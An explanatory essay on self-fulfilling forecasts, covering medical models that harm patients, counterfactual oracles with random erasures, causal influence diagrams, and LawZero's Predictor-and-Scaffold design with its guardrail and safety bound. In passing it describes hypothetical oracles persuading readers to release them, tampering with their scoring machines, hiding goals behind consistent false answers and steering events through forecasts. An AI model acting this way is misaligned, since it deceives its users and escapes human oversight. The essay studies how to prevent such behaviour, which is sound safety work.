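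The payments show that accuracy is a poor measure of benefit. The prediction that became more accurate left participants with at most $1 a round, while the other left them with at least $3 despite being right only about half the time.

### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how a medical model can do harm while appearing to improve. The harm comes from the change in treatment after doctors start using the model, whereas in the pneumonia case past treatment had distorted the records before anyone used the model.

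In their hypothetical example, a medical center gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the center decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner on average, so the center stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

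Some invented figures show what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months. Without it, only 20 of the second group do. For comparison, suppose another hospital uses a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and starts giving them a preventive drug. It has 100 patients at high risk and 100 at low risk.

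| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiotherapy model** | | |
| Survivors, slow-growing tumors | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumors | 40 | 20 |
| Ranking score | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| **Heart-attack model** | | |
| Heart attacks, high-risk patients | 40 | 15 |
| Heart attacks, low-risk patients | 10 | 10 |
| Ranking score | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The ranking score is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Using the radiotherapy model leads to 20 more deaths, but its score rises because withdrawing treatment widens the gap between the groups. The heart-attack model prevents 25 heart attacks, but its score falls because the drug narrows the gap. A hospital that judged models by this score alone would keep the radiotherapy model and might stop using the heart-attack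 model.

A calibration check would flag the radiotherapy model, which forecasts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. But it would also flag the heart-attack model, which forecasts a 40% risk for patients whose risk has fallen to 15%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after its release only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference to the outcome. For example, the 40% survival forecast could stay correct after the center withdrew radiotherapy only if radiotherapy had never helped those patients. So a model that improves outcomes by changing treatment must make some of its old forecasts wrong.

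Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting in which the model divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. There, a change in the ranking score can reveal harm only to someone who also knows the old treatment policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. Their simulations produced harmful models with rising scores even when treatment effects were moderate. Because they used no patient data, their results show that the problem can occur, but not how often. They note that it could arise in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients who are expected to do badly.

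Retraining can make such an error harder to notice. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that decides which patients can be treated with a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. It excludes patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If it excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, more of them may die, and the new records will support the exclusion. The machine may also improve without anyone finding out that it could now save them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. The first remedy leaves the model with less to learn from. The second is also flawed, because doctors who ignore a forecast may have seen something hopeful in the patient that the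 records omit.

Sometimes a forecast changes how a patient dies but not whether they die. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such prophecies operative and those that change the outcome transformative. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, and the patient dies, the records don't show whether treatment would have saved them. The prediction counts as correct either way, so a model's accuracy after release doesn't prove that its forecasts did good.

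Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the effect of using a model, rather than its accuracy. In a cluster randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which doctors can use the model, then compare results for all patients of the doctors who can use it with those for all patients of the doctors who can't. With the figures above, six-month survival would be 40% among patients whose doctors used the radiotherapy model and 50% among the rest, even though the model's ranking score had gone up.

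## Can an AI predict as if nobody will read its answer?

In the town where announcing a turnout of p percent leads to a turnout of 35 + 0.3p, a pollster who wants to be right will announce 50%. Suppose people in the town would rather know the turnout they would get if nobody published a forecast, which is 35%. Telling an AI to ignore its own influence isn't enough, because the AI also learns from how its forecasts are scored in training. If people publish every forecast and score it against the result, a forecast of 50% will come true and one of 35% won't, so the AI will learn to predict 50%.

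Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to get around this problem. On a few occasions, chosen at random, people really don't read the answer, and only those occasions count towards the oracle's reward:

1. People ask the oracle for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as the turnout at the next election. The oracle gives an answer o, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer for good. It does so rarely, and each such occasion is an erasure event, E.
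3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the result, takes it from a source that people chose in advance, and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule S.

Let I_E be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is then I_E · S(F, o), and its expected value is

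P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E],

where E with square brackets means an expectation and E alone means the erasure. The answer can't change P(E), because the device is random. It can't change F during an erasure either, because nobody reads it. The oracle is therefore a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome, and under a proper scoring rule its best answer is

o = E[F | E],

the expected value of F given that nobody reads o.

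Suppose people erase 1% of the turnout forecasts before anyone reads them, and penalize squared error only on those. An oracle that always predicts 50% is right in 99 elections out of 100, but it is scored only on the other one, where turnout is 35% and the penalty is 15² = 225. An oracle that always predicts 35% is wrong by 10.5 points in the 99 unscored elections, but its penalty is zero because it is right in the scored one.

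Armstrong and O'Rourke worried about worse things than a misleading poll. They assumed that an oracle had unlimited intelligence and that at least one possible answer would persuade readers to release it, after which it could collect the maximum reward. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answers would remove the reward for manipulation, but also any reward for being right. In their design, the persuasive answer earns nothing if people read it and a bad score if they don't. But the design doesn't protect readers from harmful answers the oracle gives for other reasons.

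The scoring rule needs more care if the oracle also chooses what to forecast. Suppose people ask which of three candidates is most likely to win, and how likely, when the true chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. With squared error, an honest probability has an expected penalty of 0.25 for the first candidate, 0.21 for the second and 0.16 for the third. The oracle would do best by naming the third, whose result is the easiest to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a family of rules that avoids this. One gives a reward of 2Fo − o², where o is the stated probability and F is 1 if the named candidate wins and 0 otherwise. An honest probability p earns p² on average, so naming the favorite earns 0.25 and naming the others earns 0.09 or 0.04.

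### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned

0.7 × unread profit + 0.6 × forecast.

The company earns 6 if nobody reads the forecast, and the trained oracle predicts 6. When people read that forecast, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The fixed point is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

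The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its error fell to zero on those, but not on the forecasts that people read. According to the formula, once the network has learned the unread profits, each company earns 30% more than its published forecast. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the average squared error is about 19, or a typical miss of more than 4.

This experiment shows what the oracle learns to predict, but it is weak evidence of safety. The network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and received only the company's identity, so it could hardly have planned to manipulate investors under any reward. In a world this simple, people could also correct the published forecasts themselves by adding 30%, but real investors would not react so predictably.

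### Breaking the path from answer to reward

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), gives a more general analysis. A causal influence diagram shows an AI's decision, the relevant facts about the world and the AI's reward, with arrows from causes to effects. The AI has an incentive to influence a fact if being able to control it would raise the highest reward the AI could expect. Everitt and colleagues prove that this incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows leads from the fact to the reward after the arrows for information the AI has no use for are deleted.

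In an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow leads from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward. The system can earn more by changing the world, and its answer gives it a way to do so. The counterfactual oracle always lacks one of the two arrows:

| | Answer affects the world | World affects the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question-answering system | Yes | Yes |
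| Counterfactual oracle, people read the answer | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, erasure | No | Yes |

The proof depends on the diagram being right. If a clerk leaks an erased answer, or people learn the same thing from another oracle, the diagram should include the arrow missing from the last row.

A companion paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), draws the same oracle with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other. The paper also covers ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that already have correct labels. The model's answers can't affect those labels, so the diagram has no arrow from answer to outcome during training. The diagram relies on the assumption that after release the model will still act as if its answers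 can't affect the outcome, even if they now do.

### Why train on random erasures?

Erasing answers may still be necessary even if ordinary training already leaves out their influence. Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such training doesn't determine how the model behaves later. Suppose people train a turnout model only on elections from before it existed, which it could not have influenced. A model that always forecasts what turnout would be if nobody read its forecast fits these records perfectly, and so does a model that forecasts actual turnout, including the effect of its own forecast. The two models give different forecasts only after people start publishing them.

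Old records also go out of date. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) restates the design as a way to keep training a model while people use it. The erased cases are the training examples. People must make sure that the answer can't influence the result they use to score it, so they may look at the question but not the answer.

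The random device has to choose the training cases after the model has answered. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, explains why. If the model can't predict which cases will become training cases, it can't notice any difference between them and the cases people use, so a model that behaves well in training cases must also behave well in the others. If it could recognize training cases in advance, it could forecast honestly in those and say anything in the rest. Christiano expects that less demanding methods will usually be good enough, but he finds it reassuring that a nearly foolproof one exists and isn't very demanding.

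The method makes learning slow. If 1% of answers are erased, people have to ask about 100 questions to get one training example. A forecast of events ten years away takes ten years to score, and nobody is allowed to read it in the meantime. Erasing more answers would speed up learning, but people would lose more of the answers they asked for.

### Versions with fewer erasures or no reward

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids losing any answers by erasing them only in the oracle's model of the world, where people always see a blank screen. The oracle works out which answer would most accurately forecast events in that blank-screen world, then displays it on a real screen for people to read.

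The oracle has to learn about blank screens from a record that contains none. Holtman suggests using occasions when people asked a different question and got an answer that told them nothing about the present one. If the oracle was forecasting bread prices during an election, that election shows what turnout is like without a turnout forecast. This works less well for popular questions. If the town has published a turnout forecast at every election for fifty years, its records include no election without one.

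In another version, the oracle needs no reward function. Christiano had asked whether a program that simply predicts the next item in a series could do the same job, and Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it could. The program keeps a history of its past predictions and of what happened next. Whenever people erase a prediction, they add a special mark to the history. For every new prediction, the program assumes that the mark comes next and estimates

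P(next observation | history, erasure mark).

If nothing leaks, this probability is the same whatever the program predicts. Armstrong adds that such a forecast is easy to interpret because it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it. By contrast, a program that looks for predictions that stay true once people read them could end up with one that nobody expected.

Armstrong also suggests running the program with and without the mark to estimate how much a prediction could influence events. For the company above, the program would predict 6 with the mark and 10.5 without it. People would have to handle the second figure carefully, since it comes from the kind of self-confirming predictor that the design is meant to replace.

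The same calculation can apply to an AI that takes actions. People choose a default action and a route by which the AI must not influence the result. The AI then evaluates each action as if that route were unchanged from how it would be after the default action. For the levee, the route could be the residents' reaction to the planner's report, and the default could be a blank report. The AI would then compare the losses for a town where nobody has read the report, 12 million and 9 million, and would have no reason to pick a plan for the effect of announcing it.

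### When reading the answer doesn't matter

For some questions, people can skip the erasures and use Armstrong and O'Rourke's other oracle, the one that picks from a short list of safe answers. They propose a test for the questions that suit it. Let L be the list, including a blank answer, and let R(a) be the reward for answer a. A question is "top answer preserving" if

argmax E[R(a) | the oracle gives the blank answer] = argmax E[R(a)],

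where argmax picks out the answer a in L with the highest expected reward. The left side is the best answer if the oracle tells people nothing, and the right side is the best answer if they read what it says. If the two are the same, this oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one.

Suppose the question is which of three stocks will rise the most this week, and the reward depends on where the named stock finishes. The test depends on how much the oracle's choice adds to a stock's price:

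| Stock | Rise if the oracle names none | Rise if named, small reaction | Rise if named, large reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 12% | 19% |
| B | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| C | 1% | 4% | 11% |

If the reaction is small, A is the only stock that finishes first when the oracle names it. If the oracle named B, B would rise by 8% and still finish behind A, which would rise by 9%. The question passes the test, even though the announcement changes A's price. If the reaction is large, any stock the oracle names will finish first. Naming C earns as much as naming A, so the oracle can pick the winner instead of predicting it.

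A question can also fail the test because any answer would become wrong once people read and reacted to it, as the forecasts for the bridge did. To apply the test, people must already know roughly how strongly readers react, and they may have to withhold some answers to learn this.

### Asking again after an erasure

When an answer is erased, people will be tempted to ask again. Suppose the town erases a turnout forecast, asks a second oracle the same question, and publishes its answer. The second oracle's answer also has a 1% chance of being erased, in which case the town publishes no forecast. The second oracle will predict 35%. So when the town erases the first oracle's answer, it nearly always publishes 35% anyway, and turnout is about 45.4%. The first oracle's reward depends on those elections, so it will learn to predict 45.4% instead of 35%.

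If the town keeps asking until it gets an answer it can read, and each oracle expects the next to reason as it does, the forecast x must satisfy

x = 35 + 0.99 × 0.3x,

which gives about 49.8%. The erasures then achieve almost nothing, because the forecast is nearly back at the fixed point of 50%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid putting an erased question to a second oracle. The first oracle predicts E[F | E₁], where E₁ is the erasure of its own answer, but people want E[F | E₁, E₂], where both oracles' answers are erased and nobody has read either. Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would follow the rule, since users presumably want answers to all their questions and could rephrase the erased ones. Even an honest user might break it by accident. For example, a town clerk whose question about turnout was erased might ask another oracle how many ballot papers to print, and the answer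 would reveal roughly what turnout to expect.

The oracle could instead assume that people will erase every later answer to the same question. But if they ask three times, they erase all three answers in only one case in a million. The oracle would almost never be scored on the world it is supposed to predict, and a town that had received no answer three times in a row might not behave normally.

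### Rival oracles

The same thing can happen without anyone asking twice. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts a world in which people read the other oracle's answer but not its own.

Two rival pollsters in the town show where this leads. When one oracle's answer disappears, voters see only the other's. Call the two forecasts a and b, and ignore the rare elections in which both disappear. Each oracle's best answer is then

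a = 35 + 0.3b, b = 35 + 0.3a,

and the only solution is 50% for both. If one starts at 35% and they take turns to adjust, they approach 50% just as the single pollster did by announcing the latest result each time. Neither oracle gains anything by influencing the election, yet the two together end up where a self-confirming forecaster would.

If both pollsters used the same random draw, they would erase their forecasts in the same elections, and both oracles would learn to predict 35%. This would require competitors to cooperate, and it would fail if somebody kept an oracle secret.

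Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding the problem requires a forecast of a world where nobody has an oracle or can build one. If people in that world could build an oracle, they would have good reason to, and its answers would influence events again. But a world where nobody can build oracles might be very different from ours. Forecasts about it might still help with some research, but they would be a poor guide to policies for delaying advanced AI. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to make these forecasts either, because no random device can make oracles impossible for a week.

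One proposed compromise is to imagine a world with a much simpler oracle that always gives the same forecast. If the simple oracle always told the town to expect a turnout of 40%, the real one would predict 35 + 0.3 × 40 = 47%. This gives a single answer about a world fairly close to ours, but somebody has to choose the 40%.

A commenter proposed a world in which oracles exist but nobody can read their predictions, as if by a law of nature. People there would have no reason to build a second oracle, since nobody could read its predictions either. The proposal makes the imagined world less strange, but it has the same training problem, because that law never holds in our world.

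### Caring about one question at a time

The derivation also assumes that the oracle's reward is episodic, so that the oracle tries to do well only on the current question. An oracle maximizing its total reward over many years could use the answers people read to influence what happens later. For example, it might alarm the town into asking for a new turnout forecast every day, or steer people towards questions that are easy to answer. Erasing one answer in a hundred would not prevent this, because the influence would come from the other 99.

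Armstrong and O'Rourke specify an episodic reward, but people can't directly write goals into a trained model. In the discussion under Dai's post, Evan Hubinger, who studies AI safety, argued that training might produce an oracle that looks beyond the current question even if the reward doesn't, because such systems may be simpler or easier for training to find. Dai replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, should weaken any tendency to give up accuracy now for an advantage later, because it adjusts the model to reduce its error on the current question.

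Random erasures strengthen Dai's point. The oracle can't tell which answers people will erase, so if it distorts its answers to influence readers, some of the distorted answers will be scored. But the penalty applies only to distortions that make an answer less accurate. A numerical answer leaves little room for distortions that don't, but a page of text may have many equally accurate wordings that may affect readers differently.

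The training method also matters. Another commenter described a method that keeps a model as long as it succeeds and replaces it at random when it fails. A model that survives this for a very long time will succeed in every episode, perhaps because it uses its answers to make later questions easier. Christiano objected that this method doesn't optimize performance within an episode, and said that most methods in use are known to do so, at least roughly. Rubi and Johannes think an episodic oracle is a plausible result of training, but they know of no way to guarantee it or test for it. Nobody in these exchanges reported an experiment.

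An oracle that cares only about the current question may still find other ways to affect its score. Alex Turner pointed out that the scoring system is a physical machine, which a sufficiently capable oracle might tamper with. Dai had written that tampering couldn't happen if a secure system only compared the answer with the recorded result. After the discussion, Dai accepted that the oracle would have to act as if it had no influence over the recorded result, even if it found a way to get some, and called this a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

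The source of the result can also be wrong for reasons the oracle didn't cause. Suppose the automatic system takes the turnout from an official website, and the oracle predicts that hackers will change the figure to 90%. The oracle then gets the most reward by answering 90%. Dai worries about a more serious case, in which the oracle expects a hostile government or another AI to take control of its reward, and so gives answers that help whoever takes control and harm the oracle's users.

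### Forecasting a plan

The counterfactual oracle has a more basic limitation for planning. Suppose a town asks it to forecast this year's flood losses to help decide whether to build a levee. During an erasure, nobody reads the answer, so nobody builds a levee because of it. Losses in erasure years average 12 million, so the oracle learns to predict 12 million. Publication doesn't influence this forecast, but the forecast contains no information about the levee.

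The town could instead ask what it would lose with a levee in place. The automatic system can score that answer only in erased years when the town has built a levee, and the council has to build it without seeing the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, warning that somebody must actually try a treatment during erasures.

An erasure hides the oracle's answer from the council, but the council still sees the weather service's warning. The erased years would so give the same misleading 13 million as the old records, unless a lottery decided whether to build. With erasures in 1% of cases and 20 plans in the lottery, each plan would be scored about once in 2,000 decisions. Even with the lottery, the oracle would learn the 9 million for a town where nobody reads the report, not the 11 million for a town that reads it and builds.

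The oracle can't learn to write plans this way. A town can build a levee from its own engineers' drawings while the oracle's forecast stays sealed, but if the drawings are part of the oracle's answer, the town has to open the answer to use them. A machine could build the levee from the answer without anyone reading it, but the oracle's reward would then depend on events its own answer caused, which is the influence that erasures are supposed to remove.

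## Can a forecast include the plan but not steer events?

A counterfactual oracle can't learn to write plans for people to carry out. Other designs include the plan in the forecast and try to keep the effects of publishing it out of the AI's training.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, explores a simple way to include a plan in a forecast. People describe a situation, and a language model predicts what somebody in it would observe. For example, a town could write the opening of a newspaper article about the third winter after it built a levee and let the model fill in the flood losses.

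The levee then enters the forecast as an observation rather than an intervention, so the model may infer that the river is dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues worried more about who would have written the text that the model predicts. If people ask for a brilliant research paper from the future, its most likely author may be an advanced AI with its own goals, and the model would then imitate that AI. They suggested describing situations to the model in which a human author is much more likely.

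### An answer and a check

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design called the Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work, which is now based at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

One proposal to stop an AI from making its own forecasts come true is to have it forecast a simulated world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else. Another instance of the same AI would predict the effects of releasing the forecast. The system would withhold the forecast if those effects went against ethical guidelines, for example by changing the result of an election.

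In the town where announcing a turnout of p percent leads to a turnout of 35 + 0.3p, the answering instance would forecast 35%, and the checking instance would predict that publishing this figure raises turnout to 45.5%. If the guidelines forbid any influence on elections, the town gets no forecast. If they allow it, the town gets the 35% forecast, which becomes wrong when people read it.

The same problem arises with the levee. If the levee is built, the answering instance would forecast losses of 9 million instead of 11 million, because nobody in its simulated world has read a report. The checking instance could predict how readers would react, but it is used only to block the answer, not to correct it.

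### Released answers as interventions

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and colleagues instead let the AI forecast the world in which people read its answer. They divide the system into a Predictor and a Scaffold. The Predictor takes a question y and some context x, and returns a probability Q(y | x). The Scaffold is separate code that calls the Predictor and can release an answer, withhold it or check it for harm.

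The Predictor treats a released answer as an intervention. It must be able to estimate

Q(y | x, do(release q)),

the probability of y if the Scaffold releases the answer q. The town could ask about several announcements, and a perfect Predictor would forecast a turnout of 41% after an announcement of 20%, 45.5% after 35%, and 50% after 50%. All three forecasts are correct. Because each question fixes the announcement, the Predictor can't make its forecast more accurate by getting the town to announce something else.

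*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, describes the training questions in the same way. Each question is how likely an event would be if the AI were to answer q, where q may not be the answer it actually gives.

Treating the answer as an intervention also prevents an error that Ortega and colleagues found in sequence models, which treated their own choices as evidence about hidden facts. Suppose the Scaffold releases a forecast of a 90% chance of flooding. The Predictor should predict that some residents will carry their furniture upstairs, but it shouldn't infer from its own announcement that a lot of snow fell in the mountains last month. In the formal design, do(release q) can change the Predictor's estimates of future events but not of past ones.

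To release a figure that will still be right after people read it, the Scaffold looks for a fixed point, which for turnout is 50%. When there are several fixed points, the Scaffold has to choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit.

A planner could ask the same kind of question about its plans. The Scaffold, or another AI that it calls, could propose the levee and ask the Predictor for flood losses with and without the levee, and with and without readers of the forecast. The Scaffold would then choose by a written rule. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) give the example of a Scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. The system checks these estimates against set limits before letting the Scaffold install the patch.

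Under this arrangement, someone or something other than the Predictor chooses the plan. A Scaffold that proposes plans and pursues an assigned goal is an agent, even if the Predictor isn't. Jaan Tallinn made a similar point about Karnofsky's tool AI in 2011. Bengio and colleagues accept this point, and their safety argument doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor.

### Learning from what people wrote

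The Predictor also has to learn about people's plans and goals without adopting them. Most of its training data would be text, which people often write to persuade or to get something done. A model trained to continue such text may learn to imitate those aims.

Bengio and colleagues therefore want to rewrite the data before training. If a mayor wrote that the levee would never fail, they would record that the mayor wrote this on a certain date. That record is true even if the mayor was wrong or lying. The Predictor must separately estimate, from all the evidence, whether the levee could fail. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements enter the data as facts.

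Another component, the Explainer, generates hidden facts that might account for a record. For the mayor's statement, one of these must be that the levee really would never fail. The Predictor estimates how likely each proposed fact is, so it is trained to judge claims as well as to predict who will make them. People could also read the proposed facts to see what a forecast depends on.

### Consequence-invariant training

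The training target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from starting with a broad prior that favors simple explanations and updating it on a fixed set of data. The posterior can be wrong if the data are poor, but it doesn't depend on what anyone wants to happen.

Consequence-invariant training never rewards or selects a model for the effects of its released answers. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if the training procedure has no information about whether an estimate led to good or bad results, it can't teach the model to aim for the good ones. This requirement rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on the effects of answers, as well as some practices that look like routine quality control.

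At the bank whose interest rates follow its forecasts, for example, an exaggerated forecast has a smaller error than the forecast that comes true. If the bank scores a model only on old records, exaggerating doesn't reduce the model's error, because its forecasts had no effect on those records. But if the bank releases one model that exaggerates and one that doesn't, then keeps the one with the smaller error, it will keep the one that exaggerates, although nobody wanted more defaults.

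Under consequence-invariant training, the bank may not choose between models in this way, but it may still train a later model on data that includes the new defaults. If it retrained a simple model each year on that year's records alone, the forecast for risky-looking applicants would approach the stable 63.3% rather than the exaggerated 70%.

Developers who follow the rule can't pick the version of the Predictor whose released forecasts turned out most accurate, even though a record of accurate public forecasts is the usual reason to trust a forecaster. They have to compare versions on data that none of the versions could have influenced.

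Rubi and Johannes object that old records don't determine how a model behaves once people read its answers, and their objection also applies here. Bengio and colleagues respond by requiring a training objective whose only best solution is the posterior, which determines an answer to every question, including questions about released forecasts. They also suggest creating small artificial situations in which a forecast changes the outcome and adding the results to the data. This answers the objection for a perfect Predictor, but nobody can compute the posterior exactly for the real world, so a trained Predictor might still be wrong about the effects of its own answers.

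### A symmetry test

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider ways of relabeling future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same probability to a question and to its relabeled version.

They illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. A forecaster announces the chance that it will go up, and any chance it announces from 25% to 75% becomes the true chance. The forecaster could therefore push the number to 5 without making a false forecast, by announcing 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above 5.

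This small world is symmetric between up and down, so if the Predictor announces 75% when the number is 3, it must announce 25% when the number is −3. A forecaster aiming for 5 would announce 75% in both cases, so it fails the test.

A forecaster aiming for 0 would pass the test. It would announce 75% at −3 and 25% at 3, which is symmetrical, and the number would keep returning to 0. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries the world has, which they don't analyze. Swapping "the town floods" with "the town stays dry" would usually change much else in the world, so the test may rule out less in a real town than on a number line.

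They require this symmetry of the training process, not of each Predictor produced during training, because a partly trained Predictor will make asymmetric errors. They also acknowledge that the symmetry would be hard to verify from the outside.

### The safety bound

Training might still produce a Predictor that steers events, even without a reward for steering. Evan Hubinger raised a similar concern about counterfactual oracles. Bengio and colleagues try to show that such an accident is unlikely.

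They begin with a harm that the designers name, such as the AI escaping human control. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, the part that blocks harmful answers, would make that harm more likely by more than a set amount, compared with never releasing any answer. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how badly they do on the training objective. Their main theorem is

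P(training has produced a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R,

and it holds at every step of training. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short because it only averages over the bands. The result is reassuring only if C × R is small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly.

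Their argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. For example, to severely harm 100 healthy users, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

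Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on that assumption, because a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in the band held that belief, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where they note that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the errors that lead to harm barely affect the training loss.

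The argument for a small C relies on consequence-invariant training. Nothing in the objective rewards a Predictor for causing the harm, so training could favor dangerous Predictors only by accident. A Predictor with a hidden goal would also have to keep its false answers to many questions consistent with no memory of earlier ones, and each false answer would reduce its accuracy. These are reasons to expect a modest C, but they don't provide a numerical estimate.

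A simpler result doesn't require C. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would approach the posterior, and the system would be safe if a guardrail based on the posterior were safe. But this doesn't help with a partly trained Predictor, the only kind anyone could build.

Both results measure danger by the posterior's estimates rather than by what would really happen. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a dangerous answer may look safe under the posterior, and the resulting harm won't count in the theorem. Bengio and colleagues also leave out scattered honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, data or priors deliberately slanted to cause harm, attacks through specially written questions, and several Predictors that influence one another, as the two rival pollsters did.

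The argument also depends on training starting from a random network. Bengio and colleagues say developers shouldn't start from an existing language model, because it may already have learned to imitate human goals. This rules out the cheapest way to build a capable Predictor, although they think experiments with a retrained language model could still provide useful evidence.

### What the guardrail compares

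Before the Scaffold releases an answer, the guardrail asks the Predictor about two worlds, one in which the Scaffold releases the answer and one in which it abstains. Let H be the harm that the designers named. The guardrail calculates

score = max{0, logit P(H | do(release)) − logit P(H | do(abstain))},

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of a probability p. If the score reaches a threshold α, the Scaffold withholds the answer.

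In the levee example, the town loses 15 million instead of 12 million if it reads the proposal and then drops the project. Comparing release with abstention can reveal this harm, which a forecast that assumes the levee is built leaves out.

The use of log-odds has a less obvious effect:

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Increase in percentage points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
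| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 2.31 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 91% | 41 | 2.31 |

With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the answer in the first row and release the one in the second. Yet 1,000 releases like the first would cause about 9 extra cases of harm, while 1,000 like the second would cause 100. This happens because log-odds rise much more when a rare harm becomes several times as likely than when a likely harm becomes somewhat more likely.

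This suits catastrophes that people want to keep very rare. It works less well when the harm is already likely, because the guardrail may then allow a large increase. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would block the second answer, but it would also block the third, which adds only one case of harm in 2,000 releases. Designers could instead add a separate limit in percentage points. A threshold of 1 with a limit of 5 points would block the first two answers and allow the third.

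Heitzig also suggests that the Predictor report a range of probabilities when its risk estimate is uncertain, and that the guardrail act on the upper end. The system could then release the answer, withhold it, or refer the decision to someone else.

The guardrail also treats abstaining as the safe choice. Suppose an AI could warn a town about a flood. If the designers defined H as any death connected with the flood, a warning might lower its probability from 50% to 20%, so the score would be zero and the Scaffold would release the warning. But if they defined H as a fatal accident during an evacuation, the warning might raise its probability from 0.1% to 1%. The guardrail would then block the warning, and people would drown in their homes. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. For a system that acts, they would replace silence with a cautious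 default action. Somebody must choose that action, just as designers must choose a baseline when they penalize side effects.

Small risks can also add up because the guardrail, like the stepwise inaction baseline, compares each release only with abstaining on that one question. If the threshold is 0.5 and ten releases in a row each score 0.4, all ten pass. But if each increase starts where the last one ended, the total is 4, and the probability of a harm rises from 0.1% to about 5.2%.

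Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the risk from the whole period of use compared with never releasing anything. The rule for single answers doesn't guarantee that the system will stay within this limit, so developers have to check that separately. One option is to set a fixed risk budget and subtract from it with each release.

### A forecast of the wrong world

Heitzig objects to any design that tells people what would happen if they never learned the forecast. Reading the forecast makes that assumption false, so the forecast may be wrong if the outcome depends on what they now believe.

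Suppose a town clerk receives the forecast of 35% turnout, publishes it, and prints ballot papers for 35% of the voters. After the announcement, 45.5% turn up, and almost one in four of them can't get a ballot paper. The forecast correctly predicted turnout if it went unpublished, but the clerk needed to know what turnout would be after publication.

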